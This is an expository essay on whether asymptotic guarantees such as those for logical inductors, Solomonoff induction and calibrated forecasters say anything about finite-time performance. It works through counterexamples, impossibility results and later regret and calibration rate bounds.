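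Logical inductors can learn a pattern across a set of sentences before they learn which of the sentences are true. Suppose an efficient program can write out a series of sets of seven sentences, and exactly three sentences in each set are true, but finding out which three would take far too long. The seven prices in each set come to add up to about $3 long before any individual price settles. The participant called such properties interesting but pointed out that they too hold only eventually, so they don't provide evidence that the prices will be sensible within a reasonable time.

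### Running times as a precedent

Kosoy first responded that the essay's criticism mostly amounts to "all results proven are only asymptotic", which is true of half of theoretical computer science. The clearest example is complexity theory, which classifies algorithms by how their running time grows as the input gets longer. The standard notation ignores constant factors and all inputs below some length, so it doesn't bound the running time on any particular input.

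If one algorithm takes 10^100 · n steps on an input of length n and another takes 2^n, complexity theory ranks the first far higher, because its running time grows linearly rather than exponentially. But the first is faster only when n is at least 341, and no computer could finish either algorithm on inputs that long. Computer scientists still treat linear growth as a good sign, and they are usually right, because people seldom devise algorithms with constants as large as 10^100.

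This is the strongest objection to the fourth premise, and it shows that the premise is false as a general principle. A statement can be logically compatible with every finite behaviour and still be evidence about finite behaviour, if its truth correlates with some of those behaviours in practice.

The participant who had proved the result about rates accepted the principle but denied that it helps logical induction. An asymptotic result is encouraging only if good finite results tend to accompany it in most cases of interest, which is why a polynomial-time algorithm is a promising sign. But if a problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, nobody would take an exponential one as a sign that the problem can be solved efficiently in practice. The participant argued that logical induction is in roughly this position, but worse, because no computable function bounds the waiting time that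 would cover all sentences.

The participant also suggested a closer comparison, with a fast randomized algorithm that is right only slightly more than half the time. Running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer would give the right result, but might take far too many runs. If the algorithm is right with probability 1/2 + 2^−100, for example, it would take on the order of 2^200 runs, or about 10^60. Similarly, an efficient version of logical induction might run each day quickly but need more days than it could ever run.

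The rejoinder is convincing about what we can infer, but it does not show that logical inductors perform badly. The impossibility proof rules out a single timetable for all sentences, though logical inductors could still learn quickly on the sentences people care about. Computer scientists have written and timed many polynomial-time algorithms, so they know how often a good growth rate comes with a good running time. Nobody has run logical inductors long enough to establish a similar connection between their guarantees in the limit and their performance in practice.

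Kosoy's other precedent, statistical learning theory, is less helpful than it looks. Kosoy cited the theorem that if a class of rules has a finite VC dimension (a measure of how flexible the rules are), choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the examples leads to the best rule in the class. But that theorem comes with the kind of result User 240 was asking for, a bound for every sample size that holds whatever distribution the examples come from.

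In the same comment, Kosoy noted that finding the best neural network by this method is computationally intractable, so practitioners use gradient descent, which improves a network in small steps. Gradient descent worked well, but according to Kosoy nobody knew why. Geyer describes a similar puzzle in statistics, where large-sample approximations often work, but not for the reasons given in the proofs. One of Geyer's examples is a model of points scattered over an area, in which nearby points affect one another. In simulations, the errors of maximum likelihood estimates closely followed a bell curve, but the best limit theorems that Geyer and a colleague could find covered only much weaker dependence between the points. A method can perform badly on finite data even when a limit theorem applies to it, and Geyer's example shows that it can also perform well when no known limit theorem applies.

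### What a theorem adds to a known algorithm

The strength of the evidence from a convergence theorem also depends on where the method came from. Suppose half of the methods researchers propose perform well early on, and that 90% of these converge, as do 60% of the methods that perform badly. Learning that a method converges then raises the probability that it performs well from 50% to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a limit theorem can provide real but weak evidence. If the inventor only wanted to satisfy the definition of convergence, as someone listing fractions might, nearly all the bad methods would converge too, and the theorem would be even weaker evidence.

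Most of this evidence is indirect, because the theorem is a clue to what sort of method the algorithm uses, and someone who can read the algorithm needs that clue less. User 240 reported that if they had seen the logical induction construction first, learning the theorems afterwards would not have made it look any more or less promising. The construction's technique of combining many traders into one might well lead to good practical algorithms, but User 240 considered that a separate matter from the theorems.

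Kosoy conceded that the definition is too weak by itself, but was optimistic partly because he expected the construction to have stronger properties than the definition requires, just as Bayesian inference does more than make people agree eventually. User 240 concluded that the two were "roughly on the same page". By then both looked to the algorithm for good finite behaviour, though Kosoy still valued the theorem as a step towards stronger theorems.

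For Solomonoff induction, the theorem is hard to separate from the construction, because the finite error bound follows in a few lines from the fact that the mixture gives every source some weight. AIXI's construction determines very little about the agent's behavior until someone chooses a prior, since a change of 10 bits can make the agent follow almost any policy. For logical induction, the construction supplies the cap on winnings, which the definition lacks, but it is a poor model for practical software. Another defender in the discussion thought no practical algorithm would look much like it, because it must find a fixed point every day, which is very hard when the traders' orders are merely continuous.

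Alignment researchers have continued the argument in other online discussions. In one, a commenter doubted that theoretical research on agents is practical. A researcher who had studied logical induction replied that, by their intuition, practical systems will be "close enough" to satisfying its definition for many results to carry over.

That intuition depends on a measure of how close a system is to satisfying the definition, and the definition does not provide one. Every finite record of prices is the beginning of some logical inductor, so no record is closer to satisfying the definition than any other. One would have to measure something else, such as how much a chosen set of traders has won by a given day. Such a measure exists for Solomonoff induction, since Li and Teng's theorems relate a predictor's expected loss on data from the mixture to its later errors.

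Another defender gave up the claim the critics were attacking, and argued that a theory of bounded reasoning should not promise that an agent will act well in any particular situation, because the agent may not yet have learned how to respond to it. On this view, the theory can only describe how the agent changes, and the most one can expect is that, "if nothing kills us", it will move in the right direction over time.

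Some defenders have begun to cite experiments. In a separate exchange, a sceptic complained that research on idealized agents has persistently failed to connect its models to real systems. A defender replied by citing work in which training a language model on a task resembling Solomonoff induction improved its predictions of ordinary text. Such results are direct evidence about systems that run for a finite time, and their strength as evidence doesn't depend on the proof that Solomonoff's predictor converges.

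## Which failures a limit guarantee excludes

Defenders of limit theorems can argue that a limit guarantee permanently excludes some failures, and that this matters even to people who will never reach the limit. They don't have to make the stronger claim that the theorems predict good early behaviour.

### Failures that end and failures that recur forever

Call a failure temporary if it happens for the last time at some step, however late, and permanent if it keeps recurring forever. For a predictor whose error at step n is e_n, a permanent failure means:

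There is an ε > 0 such that e_n > ε at infinitely many steps n.

This is the exact opposite of convergence, so a convergence theorem rules out every permanent failure of this kind but no temporary ones. It therefore rules out the squaring predictor, which makes only five errors in the first million steps but never stops making them, and allows the late starter, which makes 10^100 errors and then stops.

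The definition of a logical inductor excludes several permanent failures, including prices that swing between 40 and 60 cents forever and unlimited losses to an efficient trader who takes limited risks.

The probabilities of a reasoner who learns from proofs can swing forever, since someone else may choose the order in which the proofs arrive. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes starting beliefs that resist this. They treat mathematical facts as random draws, made one at a time. Any unsettled sentence could be drawn next, so its probability can't fall below the chance of drawing it. Its negation could also be drawn next, so its probability can't rise above one minus the chance of drawing the negation. No order of proofs can push the probability past these limits, and the beliefs converge.

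Even a terrible belief about a single mathematical sentence is usually temporary. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner who is 100% sure both that a program prints 0 on input 7 and that it prints 1, until someone runs it. The failure becomes permanent if the reasoner repeats it on input 8, input 9 and every later input. A theorem about the sequence of inputs excludes this repeated failure, which a theorem about each input separately allows.

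Observation can't show that a failure is permanent, because a method that has failed a million times might never fail again. But people can sometimes prove from a method's design that it will keep failing. Such a proof is useful because more data or running time eventually fixes temporary failures but not permanent ones.

### A method that never learns the right probability

The best example of such a proof at work comes from the research that led to logical induction. Garrabrant (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of online posts, describes an attempt to adapt Solomonoff's idea to mathematical questions. A slow program E prints an endless string of bits, such as whether each sentence on a list is provable. The method must guess bit N long before E prints it. Ordinary Solomonoff induction would settle on E itself as the best explanation of the bits, which is no help because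 E is too slow. Garrabrant's method therefore limits the time that each candidate program may use:

1. Run E in the background and record the bits it has printed so far.
2. Draw a candidate program at random, with short programs much likelier than long ones. The candidate may flip coins, and it must guess bit i within a time limit that grows with i.
3. If the candidate guesses any recorded bit wrongly, discard it and draw another.
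4. When a candidate gets every recorded bit right, output its guess for bit N.

The method's probability that bit N is a 1 is the chance that this procedure outputs a 1.

Some bits take too long to compute and look like tosses of a biased coin to any faster program. The method should learn the coin's probability for these bits. Garrabrant had good reason to expect that it would, because a candidate that guesses such bits with the right frequency is more likely to have a perfect record than one that guesses with a wrong frequency. This advantage grows without limit as the record gets longer, so it should eventually outweigh any difference in program length.

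A month later Garrabrant published a case in which this doesn't happen. Suppose that computing f(n) takes 2^n steps, and that to any faster program the values of f look like independent tosses of a coin that gives a 1 one third of the time. The program E prints these bits:

- For even n, bit n is f(n).
- For odd n = 2k + 1, bit n is 1 if f(2k + 1) and f(10^k) differ, and 0 if they are equal.

Candidates have about n² steps to guess bit n, which is too few to compute f(n) once n is large. The right probability of a 1 is therefore 1/3 for even bits. For odd bits it is 4/9, the chance that two tosses of the coin differ.

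The method goes wrong at bits 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on. For example, k = 10 links bit 21 to bit 10^10. A candidate has only 441 steps for bit 21, and computing f(21) takes about two million, so it does best to guess 1 with probability 4/9. At bit 10^10 it has 10^20 steps. That is still too few to compute f(10^10), the bit it has to guess, but more than enough to compute f(21) and look up its own earlier guess.

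If f(21) is 0, bits 21 and 10^10 are equal. A candidate that guesses them differently must get one wrong, and the method will discard it once E has printed both. If f(21) is 1, the bits differ, and the method will likewise discard a candidate that guesses them equal. The candidates that do best therefore repeat their guess for bit 2k + 1 at bit 10^k when f(2k + 1) is 0, and reverse it when f(2k + 1) is 1. Among these candidates, the proportion that guess 1 at bit 10^k is 4/9 in the first case and 5/9 in the second.

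The correct probability is still 1/3. The candidate computed its old guess without any information about f(10^k), so the guess is no evidence about that bit. The method's probability for these bits is therefore off by 1/9 or 2/9, and it switches between the two wrong values forever.

If a candidate ignores the link and gives a 1 at bit 10^k its correct overall probability of 1/3, it assigns each observed pair of linked bits at most two thirds of the probability that a copying candidate assigns. Each pair therefore cuts its weight relative to the copying candidate's by at least a third, so its weight approaches 0.

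### Why more computing time does not help

Raising the time limit from n² to n^10 steps doesn't solve the problem. The function 2^n overtakes n^10 at n = 59, so from bit 59 onwards a candidate still can't compute f(n) in time. At bit 10^k it can compute f(2k + 1) even more easily than before. If the limit grew faster than 2^n, replacing f with a harder function would bring the problem back. Running the method for longer doesn't help either, because the better candidates fall further behind.

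The method fails because it rewards a perfect record on all the questions together, so a candidate that now has plenty of time must stay consistent with guesses it made in a hurry. Garrabrant believed that any method that samples programs by their simplicity and number of correct answers would fail for this reason. The argument is informal. Garrabrant had not written out a full proof, and had to narrow an earlier example after a commenter found a gap in it.

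Nobody could observe the method failing on this E, because the ninth bit depends on f(10,000). E needs about 2^10,000 steps to print that bit, and until then the method has at most eight bits for testing its candidates. The example is as remote from practice as any limit guarantee, but it exposes a flaw in the scoring that does not depend on these enormous numbers. The flaw can appear wherever a hurried early guess is logically tied to a later question and the scoring requires the answers to agree.

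The analysis of the limit also shows that the scoring has to change to correct a method that gave 4/9 where 1/3 was right. Without that analysis, someone might reasonably attribute the error to too little data.

Garrabrant first suggested a repair in another post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. The new version combines only guesses made with the same amount of time, which removes the pressure to agree with the method's "past dumber self". Garrabrant had no positive results for it.

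A different design succeeded. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a test based on the first digits of numbers. The proportion of powers of 3 that begin with a 1 approaches log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. Some powers of 3, such as 3↑↑↑3, are far too large for anyone to find their first digit. A good reasoner should give a probability of about 0.301 that such a number begins with a 1.

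The algorithm looks for a simple class of sentences that contains the one in question, then checks whether any quickly recognizable part of the class has a noticeably different proportion of true sentences. If no part does, it uses the proportion for the whole class as its probability. Its probabilities provably converge to the right value on every pattern of this kind, including patterns not built into it. However, it was not designed to keep its answers to different questions logically consistent in the limit. Logical induction, published later the same year, achieved both this consistency and the convergence on patterns.

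### Goals that no method reaches even eventually

A method that meets a goal by some deadline and keeps meeting it also meets it in the limit. So a proof that no method can meet a goal in the limit also rules out meeting it by any deadline and continuing to meet it. But a proof that a method meets a goal in the limit does not imply that it does so by any particular deadline.

Putnam's diagonal argument is the classic case. The goal is a computable predictor that converges on every computable sequence. Putnam's own proof was somewhat involved, but Sterkenburg shows that a few lines are enough. With an allowance for rounding, they are:

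1. Take any computable predictor.
2. Before each bit, calculate the predictor's probabilities closely enough to find a bit to which it gives at most 0.6. Make that the next bit of the sequence.
3. A program can follow these instructions, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor's error is at least 0.4 at every step, so it never converges.

For example, take the predictor that assigns a probability of (m+1)/(n+2) to the next bit being 1 after m ones in n bits. It starts at 1/2, so we can choose 0. The probability of a 1 then falls to 1/3, so we choose 1, which brings it back to 1/2. If we choose 0 at every tie, the sequence alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. Although this pattern is simple, the predictor never assigns the correct bit a probability above 1/2.

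The predictor fails from the first bit, so this theorem about the limit also describes any finite run. But the sequence is built to defeat one predictor. If we know that the data are one of 1,000 listed computable sequences, we can always predict the next bit that most of the remaining candidates share. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so we make at most nine. Putnam's argument rules out a computable predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence, but not one that does very well on the sequences someone cares about.

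Solomonoff's predictor escapes the argument because it is not computable. Sterkenburg uses a second construction to show that no program can even approximate its probabilities from below, by producing ever-higher lower bounds. Suppose such a program existed. A second program could then print 1s until the lower bound for another 1 exceeds one half, print a 0, and repeat forever. Each run of 1s must end, because Solomonoff's predictor learns any computable sequence that consists of 1s from some point on. The whole sequence would be computable, yet the predictor would give each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below one half, which contradicts its convergence on computable sequences.

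A user of Solomonoff's predictor therefore has to decide when to stop approximating and predict. If a program can make that decision, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, the user has no rule to follow for when to stop.

### Beliefs about arithmetic that no program can approach

A similar theorem limits what any reasoner can come to believe about arithmetic. When a true claim has the form "every number has property A", and a program can check each number, it seems reasonable that a reasoner's confidence in the claim should approach 1 as it checks more cases.

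Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that any computable method that meets this condition and has reasonably coherent beliefs gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true statements of a slightly more complex form. These statements begin with "for every" followed by "there is", as in "for every number there is a larger prime". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarizes the result in its announcement *New report* (2014).

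Let G be a self-referential sentence equivalent to "the probability of G is below 0.01 on infinitely many days".

1. Suppose that G is false. Then from some day onwards, the probability of G is never below 0.01. This is a true claim that a program can check day by day, so the reasoner's confidence in it approaches 1.
2. That claim implies that G is false. A coherent reasoner's probability for G must therefore approach 0, which takes it below 0.01. This contradicts step 1.
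3. So G is true. Its probability is then below 0.01 on infinitely many days, so if the probability has a limit, the limit is at most 0.01.

The same argument works with any positive number in place of 0.01.

This theorem guided the design of logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner about mathematics, and cited Sawin and Demski to explain why no computable method can have them all. They kept coherence in the limit and the rule against becoming certain of anything without proof, but dropped the requirement that the reasoner become certain of every true universal claim. For example, the deductive process can confirm, for one proof after another, that the proof does not derive a contradiction from the axioms of Peano arithmetic. But those axioms don't prove that no such proof exists, so the price of that claim approaches a limit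 below $1. Logical induction thus allows one kind of permanent failure in order to exclude others, and avoiding that failure would require giving up one of the other properties.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove a harsher result for a stronger condition. They require the probability of every sentence of the form "there is a number with property A", however complex A is, to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one number up to n has A. Together with the usual laws of probability, this forces the reasoner to give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

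The proof goes up one level of complexity at a time. For the simplest existence claims, if some number has the property, the axioms prove it. For a more complex claim, the probabilities of the individual cases are already 1 or 0, and the condition then makes the claim's probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. But Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. So no program can compute the required probabilities, even as the limit of endless approximations.

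Without that condition, Mercier and colleagues find coherent probabilities that a program can approximate in the limit, and prove that nothing easier to compute is possible. They don't regard this as a success, because at any finite stage the user can't tell how close the approximation is, or even whether it is too high or too low. "For finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile," they write. They contrast this with large-sample statistics, where a reasonable known rate of convergence can justify trusting the result.

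This complaint is fair against anyone who needs the limiting probabilities. It is less damaging to logical induction, because a program can compute each day's prices exactly and theorems such as provability induction are about those prices, though the theorems don't bound how many days the prices take to converge.

### Limiting prices that fail the criterion

A process can satisfy a limit criterion even if the state it converges to does not. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, proves that a market whose prices never change cannot be a logical inductor. Every logical inductor's prices converge, so a market that used the limiting prices from day 1 onward would not be a logical inductor.

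To see why, suppose that the axioms mention an endless string of bits but don't determine any of them. There are 2^m possibilities for the first m bits, exactly one of which is true. The fixed prices of these possibilities must add up to $1, or a trader could make a sure profit every day. At least one possibility therefore costs no more than 2^−m dollars, which is about a tenth of a cent when m = 10.

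A trader can go through all these sentences in order. Each day it sells yesterday's shares and spends $1 on the next sentence. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so it never risks more than $1. When it reaches the cheap sentence about the first ten bits, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, which would be worth at least $1,024 if the sentence were true. The possible winnings grow without limit as the strings get longer. The definition of a logical inductor counts possible winnings on undecided sentences, so this trader exploits the market.

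The limiting prices nevertheless incorporate every proof, so one can conclude that the criterion is slightly too strict. The trader's winnings are unlimited only if the bits follow a pattern with no finite description, and even then its holdings are worthless on most days. The post suggests two ways to relax the criterion. One would ignore winnings that occur only in a set of scenarios with total probability 0. The other would require the trader's wealth to grow towards infinity rather than just reach ever-higher peaks. A commenter sketched a different trader that would still exploit constant prices under the second proposal.

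This seems to matter little in practice. A researcher who had worked on the question recalled an unpublished proof that a relaxed criterion, which permits constant prices, is equivalent to the original for methods that must work with every deductive process. Still, the result shows that failing the criterion does not by itself make a set of prices bad.

### When a permanent failure is worth accepting

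A limit criterion is useful as a sanity check in cases like Garrabrant's, or when a dogmatic prior will keep AIXI on a bad policy forever. User 240 accepted the definition of a logical inductor in this role, but also warned that a method might have to fail in some of the ways the criterion forbids to perform well in finite time.

If a coin's chance of heads might change, a method that fails the limit test can be much better than one that passes it. Suppose we estimate the chance from the last 100 tosses only. If the chance is always 0.5, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05 forever, so it never converges. The straight rule, which uses every toss, does converge. Now suppose the chance changes to 0.9 after a million tosses. A hundred tosses later, the 100-toss method gives about 0.9, while the straight rule gives 0.50004 and needs another million tosses to reach 0.7.

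A defender can reply that a better method would pass the test and also adapt quickly. A Bayesian predictor could consider every toss at which the coin might change, and weight a change at toss t in proportion to 1/(t(t+1)). It still converges if the coin never changes. The hypothesis of a change after a million tosses starts about 40 bits behind, but each toss after the change provides about half a bit of evidence for it, so the predictor catches up within about 100 tosses. By then it has to track up to a million possible change points, while the simpler method only remembers 100 tosses. In this example, a predictor can learn quickly and still converge, but saving memory requires the permanent failure.

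Real machines can't avoid all such failures. A computer with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many possible states, so it can give only finitely many predictions. It therefore can't converge to the exact chance of heads for most coins, however long it runs. This doesn't matter in practice if its predictions are accurate to 15 decimal places. But Garrabrant's method fails by at least 1/9, and more memory or time wouldn't reduce the error.

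## Whether limit results lead to results about rates

Defenders of limit theorems also argue that these theorems help researchers find bounds that hold at finite times. One defender, Kosoy, made a checkable prediction of this kind in 2017, just after publishing the limit theorem about forecasting with partial patterns, which the paper calls incomplete models. An incomplete model allows a range of probabilities for the next bit instead of fixing one. For example, the model "every second bit repeats the bit before it" requires the probability of a 1 to be either 0 or 1 at even steps, depending on the previous bit, and allows any probability at odd steps.

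The theorem covers infinite lists of such models but gives no rate. Kosoy predicted a bound, like the regret bounds of online learning, on the total distance between the forecasts and the range that a correct model allows. Kosoy expected this bound to depend on the model's starting weight.

### The inequality of 2017

Kosoy could already give one finite inequality. The forecaster is a market like the logical induction algorithm, with gamblers in place of traders. Gambler k has weight ξ(k), and its copy with budget c has weight ζ(c). Suppose that up to step m, gambler k's bets could never have lost as much as b. Then its possible winnings up to step m are at most

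[sum of ξ(j) · ζ(c) · c over all j and c] / [ξ(k) · sum of ζ(c) over all c > b]

As with the cap for logical induction, gambler k can win only what the others lose. The numerator is the most that all the copies together can lose, and the denominator is the combined weight of the copies of gambler k whose budgets are too large to restrict it.

The proof in Kosoy's paper uses weights of 1/k² for the kth gambler and 1/c³ for a budget of c. With b = 1, the cap is about 13.4 · k², which is 1,340 for the tenth gambler and 13.4 million for the thousandth. In the published logical induction algorithm, the cap instead doubles with each place in the list. The proof also makes gambler k wait until step k to join, but Kosoy explained in the discussion that the gamblers needed for the theorem place bounded bets, so they could all join at the start.

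Kosoy described the inequality as something like a bound on the number of mistakes, not on the time of convergence. Even bounding the number of mistakes takes a further argument, because the inequality limits winnings, and a forecast can be wrong while no gambler is profiting from it. The forecasts in the 2017 theorem concern the entire future, so some bets stay open for a very long time. To avoid overcommitting, the gambler in the proof places a new bet only when its earlier ones are nearly settled. The proof shows that, with probability 1, the total advantage that wrong forecasts offer this gambler is finite, but it doesn't give a number for that total.

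### Regret bounds for incomplete models

Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that represent uncertainty by a set of probability distributions and choose the action with the best guaranteed result. In the master's thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy applied the idea to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms. In the simplest bandit problem, each arm has one fixed distribution of rewards. In Kosoy's version, each arm has a fixed set of distributions over outcomes, and an adversary picks one from the set in every round. Regret then compares the agent's reward with what the best arm guarantees. Kosoy proved upper bounds on this regret for classes of hypotheses with a linear structure.

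Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended this to a general theory. A model assigns to each action a convex set of distributions over what the agent might observe. Nature may choose any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened. The agent has a list of N models, at least one of which is correct, and forecasts what it will observe. For each correct model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

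total squared error ≤ ln(2N/δ)

The error is the Hellinger distance between the forecast and the nearest distribution the model allows, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Each round's squared error is an average over the actions the agent might take. With 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, the bound on the total squared error is about 12.2, however many rounds there are. The squared error can therefore exceed 0.01 in at most 1,220 rounds.

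The proof again uses a market. Each model has a bettor who starts with a share 1/(2N) of all the money. The odds keep the total constant whatever the outcome, while the bettor for a correct model tends to gain when the forecasts are wrong. Since that bettor can never own more than the total, the total error must be finite. For a bettor with starting share w, the bound is ln(1/(wδ)), so it depends on the starting share as Kosoy had predicted.

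For a sequence of bits, the difference in probability is at most √2 times the Hellinger distance. The total squared deviation from the allowed range is therefore at most 2 ln(2N/δ), or 24.4 in the example.

The 2017 setting does not fit directly into this framework, because a 2025 model depends only on the current action, not on earlier rounds. If each round produces two bits, such a model can express "every second bit repeats the bit before it", but not "bit 2n repeats bit n", which links bits that are further and further apart. But the prediction bound holds no matter how the agent chooses its actions, so we can treat the whole record so far as the "action". The bound then covers any finite list of incomplete models, as long as each forecast is for one step ahead.

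So Kosoy's prediction was correct for finite lists. The form of the bound suggests that an infinite list with unequal starting shares would also work, but Appel and Kosoy prove the bound only for finite lists and for infinite classes that a finite list can approximate. Neither result gives a rate for the original theorem's forecasts of the entire future.

Choosing actions requires more than accurate forecasts. Suppose a correct model guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 from some arm, the arm actually yields 0.8, and the agent keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is too optimistic, but it counts as perfectly accurate under the model, which only sets a minimum. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor who profits when the reward forecasts are too high. With δ = 0.01, this limits the total overestimate to about 4.7√T after T rounds, or 4,700 after a million.

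The regret bound combines these two limits with a quantity d(ε), which is roughly the reward per round that an agent can miss while its forecasts stay within ε of a correct model. This quantity determines which classes of models allow a useful rate. If d(ε) is proportional to ε, regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. If d(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no agent can keep its regret below T^q for any q less than 1.

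For example, consider a task that repeats in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, where an adversary partly controls what happens next. The regret after T episodes is of the order of

√(H² · S³ · A · T)

With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, the bound is about 632√T. Regret cannot exceed T here, so the bound is trivial for the first 400,000 episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm is also too slow to run on anything but small problems, and nobody knows whether a fast one can match its regret.

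These results avoid traps by assuming that the environment resets after every episode. Anything a robot breaks in one episode is repaired by the next. An agent like AIXI gets no resets, so the bounds do not help it with the two doors.

How much credit the limit theorem deserves is debatable. Appel and Kosoy attribute the market idea to logical induction, to Kosoy's 2017 paper and to earlier work by Glenn Shafer, Vladimir Vovk and Akimichi Takemura. But d(ε) adapts a quantity that Dylan Foster and colleagues had developed for finite-time bounds, so the limit theorem contributed a construction to a field that already had methods for proving rates.

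### Calibrated forecasting

Calibration offers a longer record. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the days on which it gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. For each forecast p, let n(p) be the number of days on which the forecaster gave it and m(p) the number of those days on which it rained. The calibration error after T days is

the sum of |m(p) − p · n(p)| over all forecasts p.

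If it rains on five of the ten days with a forecast of 30%, those days contribute |5 − 3| = 2.

No deterministic forecaster can keep this error small on every sequence. An adversary can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the error is at least T/2. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomizes can make the average error per day approach 0 on every sequence of weather. The adversary may know the method and all past forecasts, but not today's random draw.

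The corresponding rate is that the expected total error over T days grows no faster than T^(2/3), up to a constant. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives a short derivation that allows only m evenly spaced forecasts. Rounding to this grid adds an error of about T/m, and random fluctuations at the grid points add about √(mT). After a million days, these two errors are about 100,000 and 3,200 for a grid of 10 points, and about 1,000 and 31,600 for a grid of 1,000 points. The best choice is near T^(1/3) = 100 points, where each error is about 10,000 and the average error is about 0.02 per day.

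Mannor and Stoltz (2009), in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*, derive the limit theorem for calibration from finite bounds. They prove rates for any finite number of outcomes, and note that a rate for two outcomes already follows from a procedure of Foster and Vohra's. Mannor and Stoltz's forecaster uses a coarse grid for a fixed number of rounds, then a finer grid for longer, and so on forever. The rate is much worse with many outcomes. For A outcomes, the average error after T rounds is of the order of T^(−1/(A+1)), so with ten outcomes, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 10^11 rounds, ignoring constants.

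The T^(2/3) bound then stood for more than two decades. For most of that time the best lower bound was √T, which comes from fair coin flips. The number of heads in T flips typically differs from T/2 by an amount on the order of √T, so even a forecaster who always gives 50% has an error of that size. In 2021 Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised the lower bound to T^0.528. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues raised it again in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) and made the first improvement to the upper bound, though they didn't calculate the new exponent. Dai and Fishelson calculated one in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (October 2026).

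| Bound on expected calibration error | Growth | After a million days, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Upper, Foster and Vohra | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Upper, Dagan and colleagues | T^(2/3 − η), for some unspecified η > 0 | unknown |
| Upper, Dai and Fishelson | T^0.662942288 | 9,500 |
| Lower, Dagan and colleagues | T^0.54389 | 1,830 |
| Lower, Qiao and Valiant | T^0.528 | 1,470 |
| Lower, coin flips | T^0.5 | 1,000 |

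The recent progress came from studying a board game. In each round, one player points at an empty cell in a row of n cells, and the other puts a plus or a minus there. The second player may also remove any minuses to the left of that cell and any pluses to its right. The first player wants many signs remaining at the end, and the second wants few. Each cell corresponds to a range of forecasts, and its sign shows whether forecasts in that range have been too high or too low so far. When the chance of rain later falls on the side of such a forecast that offsets the earlier error, the forecaster can repeat the forecast and cancel some of that error, which corresponds to removing the sign.

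Dagan and colleagues proved that if the second player can keep the number of signs after n rounds below about n^(1−ε), then a forecaster can keep its error below about T^(2/3 − ε/18). They also found a strategy for the second player that achieves the first bound. Dai and Fishelson found a simpler strategy that they could optimize numerically, and they converted it into a forecaster with less loss.

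The 2024 result was an existence proof. The proof starts with a forecaster who knows the probability of rain each day, then uses a general theorem about games to show that some forecaster can do as well without knowing it. That theorem does not give an efficient way to calculate the forecasts. Zhang supplied a polynomial-time algorithm two years later, which is a good precedent for people who value logical induction as an existence proof. However, the algorithm's bound of about T^3.5 · log T operations for T days exceeds 10^21 for a million days.

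Rates for some related measures are settled. If we ignore calibration error up to a fixed tolerance, the average of what remains shrinks like 1/√T, and *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) proves that no forecaster can improve on this. "Smooth" calibration error treats nearby forecasts, such as 50% and 50.1%, as almost the same. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that total smooth calibration error must grow at least like √T, which matches a known upper bound.

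These rates hold for every possible sequence because calibration is a weak requirement. Suppose it rains every day for the first half of a period and never in the second. A forecaster who gives 50% every day is perfectly calibrated over the whole period despite having learned nothing about the pattern. The rates also depend on the forecaster seeing the weather right after each forecast. Logical induction assigns probabilities to sentences long before they are proved, so the calibration rates do not apply to it.

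### Classifiers that learn arbitrarily slowly

Some limit theorems provably cannot lead to a general rate. In 1977 the statistician Charles Stone proved that certain classification methods are universally consistent, meaning that their error approaches the lowest possible whatever distribution the examples come from. In 1982 Luc Devroye proved that no method has a rate that holds for every distribution. For any method and any sequence of errors that falls to 0, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the method learns at least that slowly, provided the sequence starts low enough. Such a distribution exists even among those where some rule classifies every example correctly.

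For example, suppose a separate coin flip decides each point's label in advance, and the points are divided into groups. Group j has probability 1/(j(j+1)), spread evenly over 10^(10^j) points. The groups from the second onwards have a total probability of 1/2, and each has at least 10^100 points. After 10^98 examples, a learner has seen at most 1% of the points in any of these groups and can only guess the labels of the rest. Its error is still at least 0.247, on average over the coin flips. Larger groups would keep the error this high for as long as we like.

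A rate becomes possible once we restrict the rules that might be correct. *A Theory of Universal Learning*, by Olivier Bousquet and colleagues, shows exactly how much restriction is necessary by determining which classes of rules have each of the three universal rates described earlier: exponential, linear (1/n) and arbitrarily slow. This result assumes that the examples are independent and that rules in the class can get arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy.

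A game determines whether a class allows an exponential rate. In each round, an opponent names a point, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent then reveals a label. At least one rule in the class must be consistent with all the labels revealed so far. The class allows an exponential rate exactly when the learner has a strategy that makes only finitely many mistakes against every opponent.

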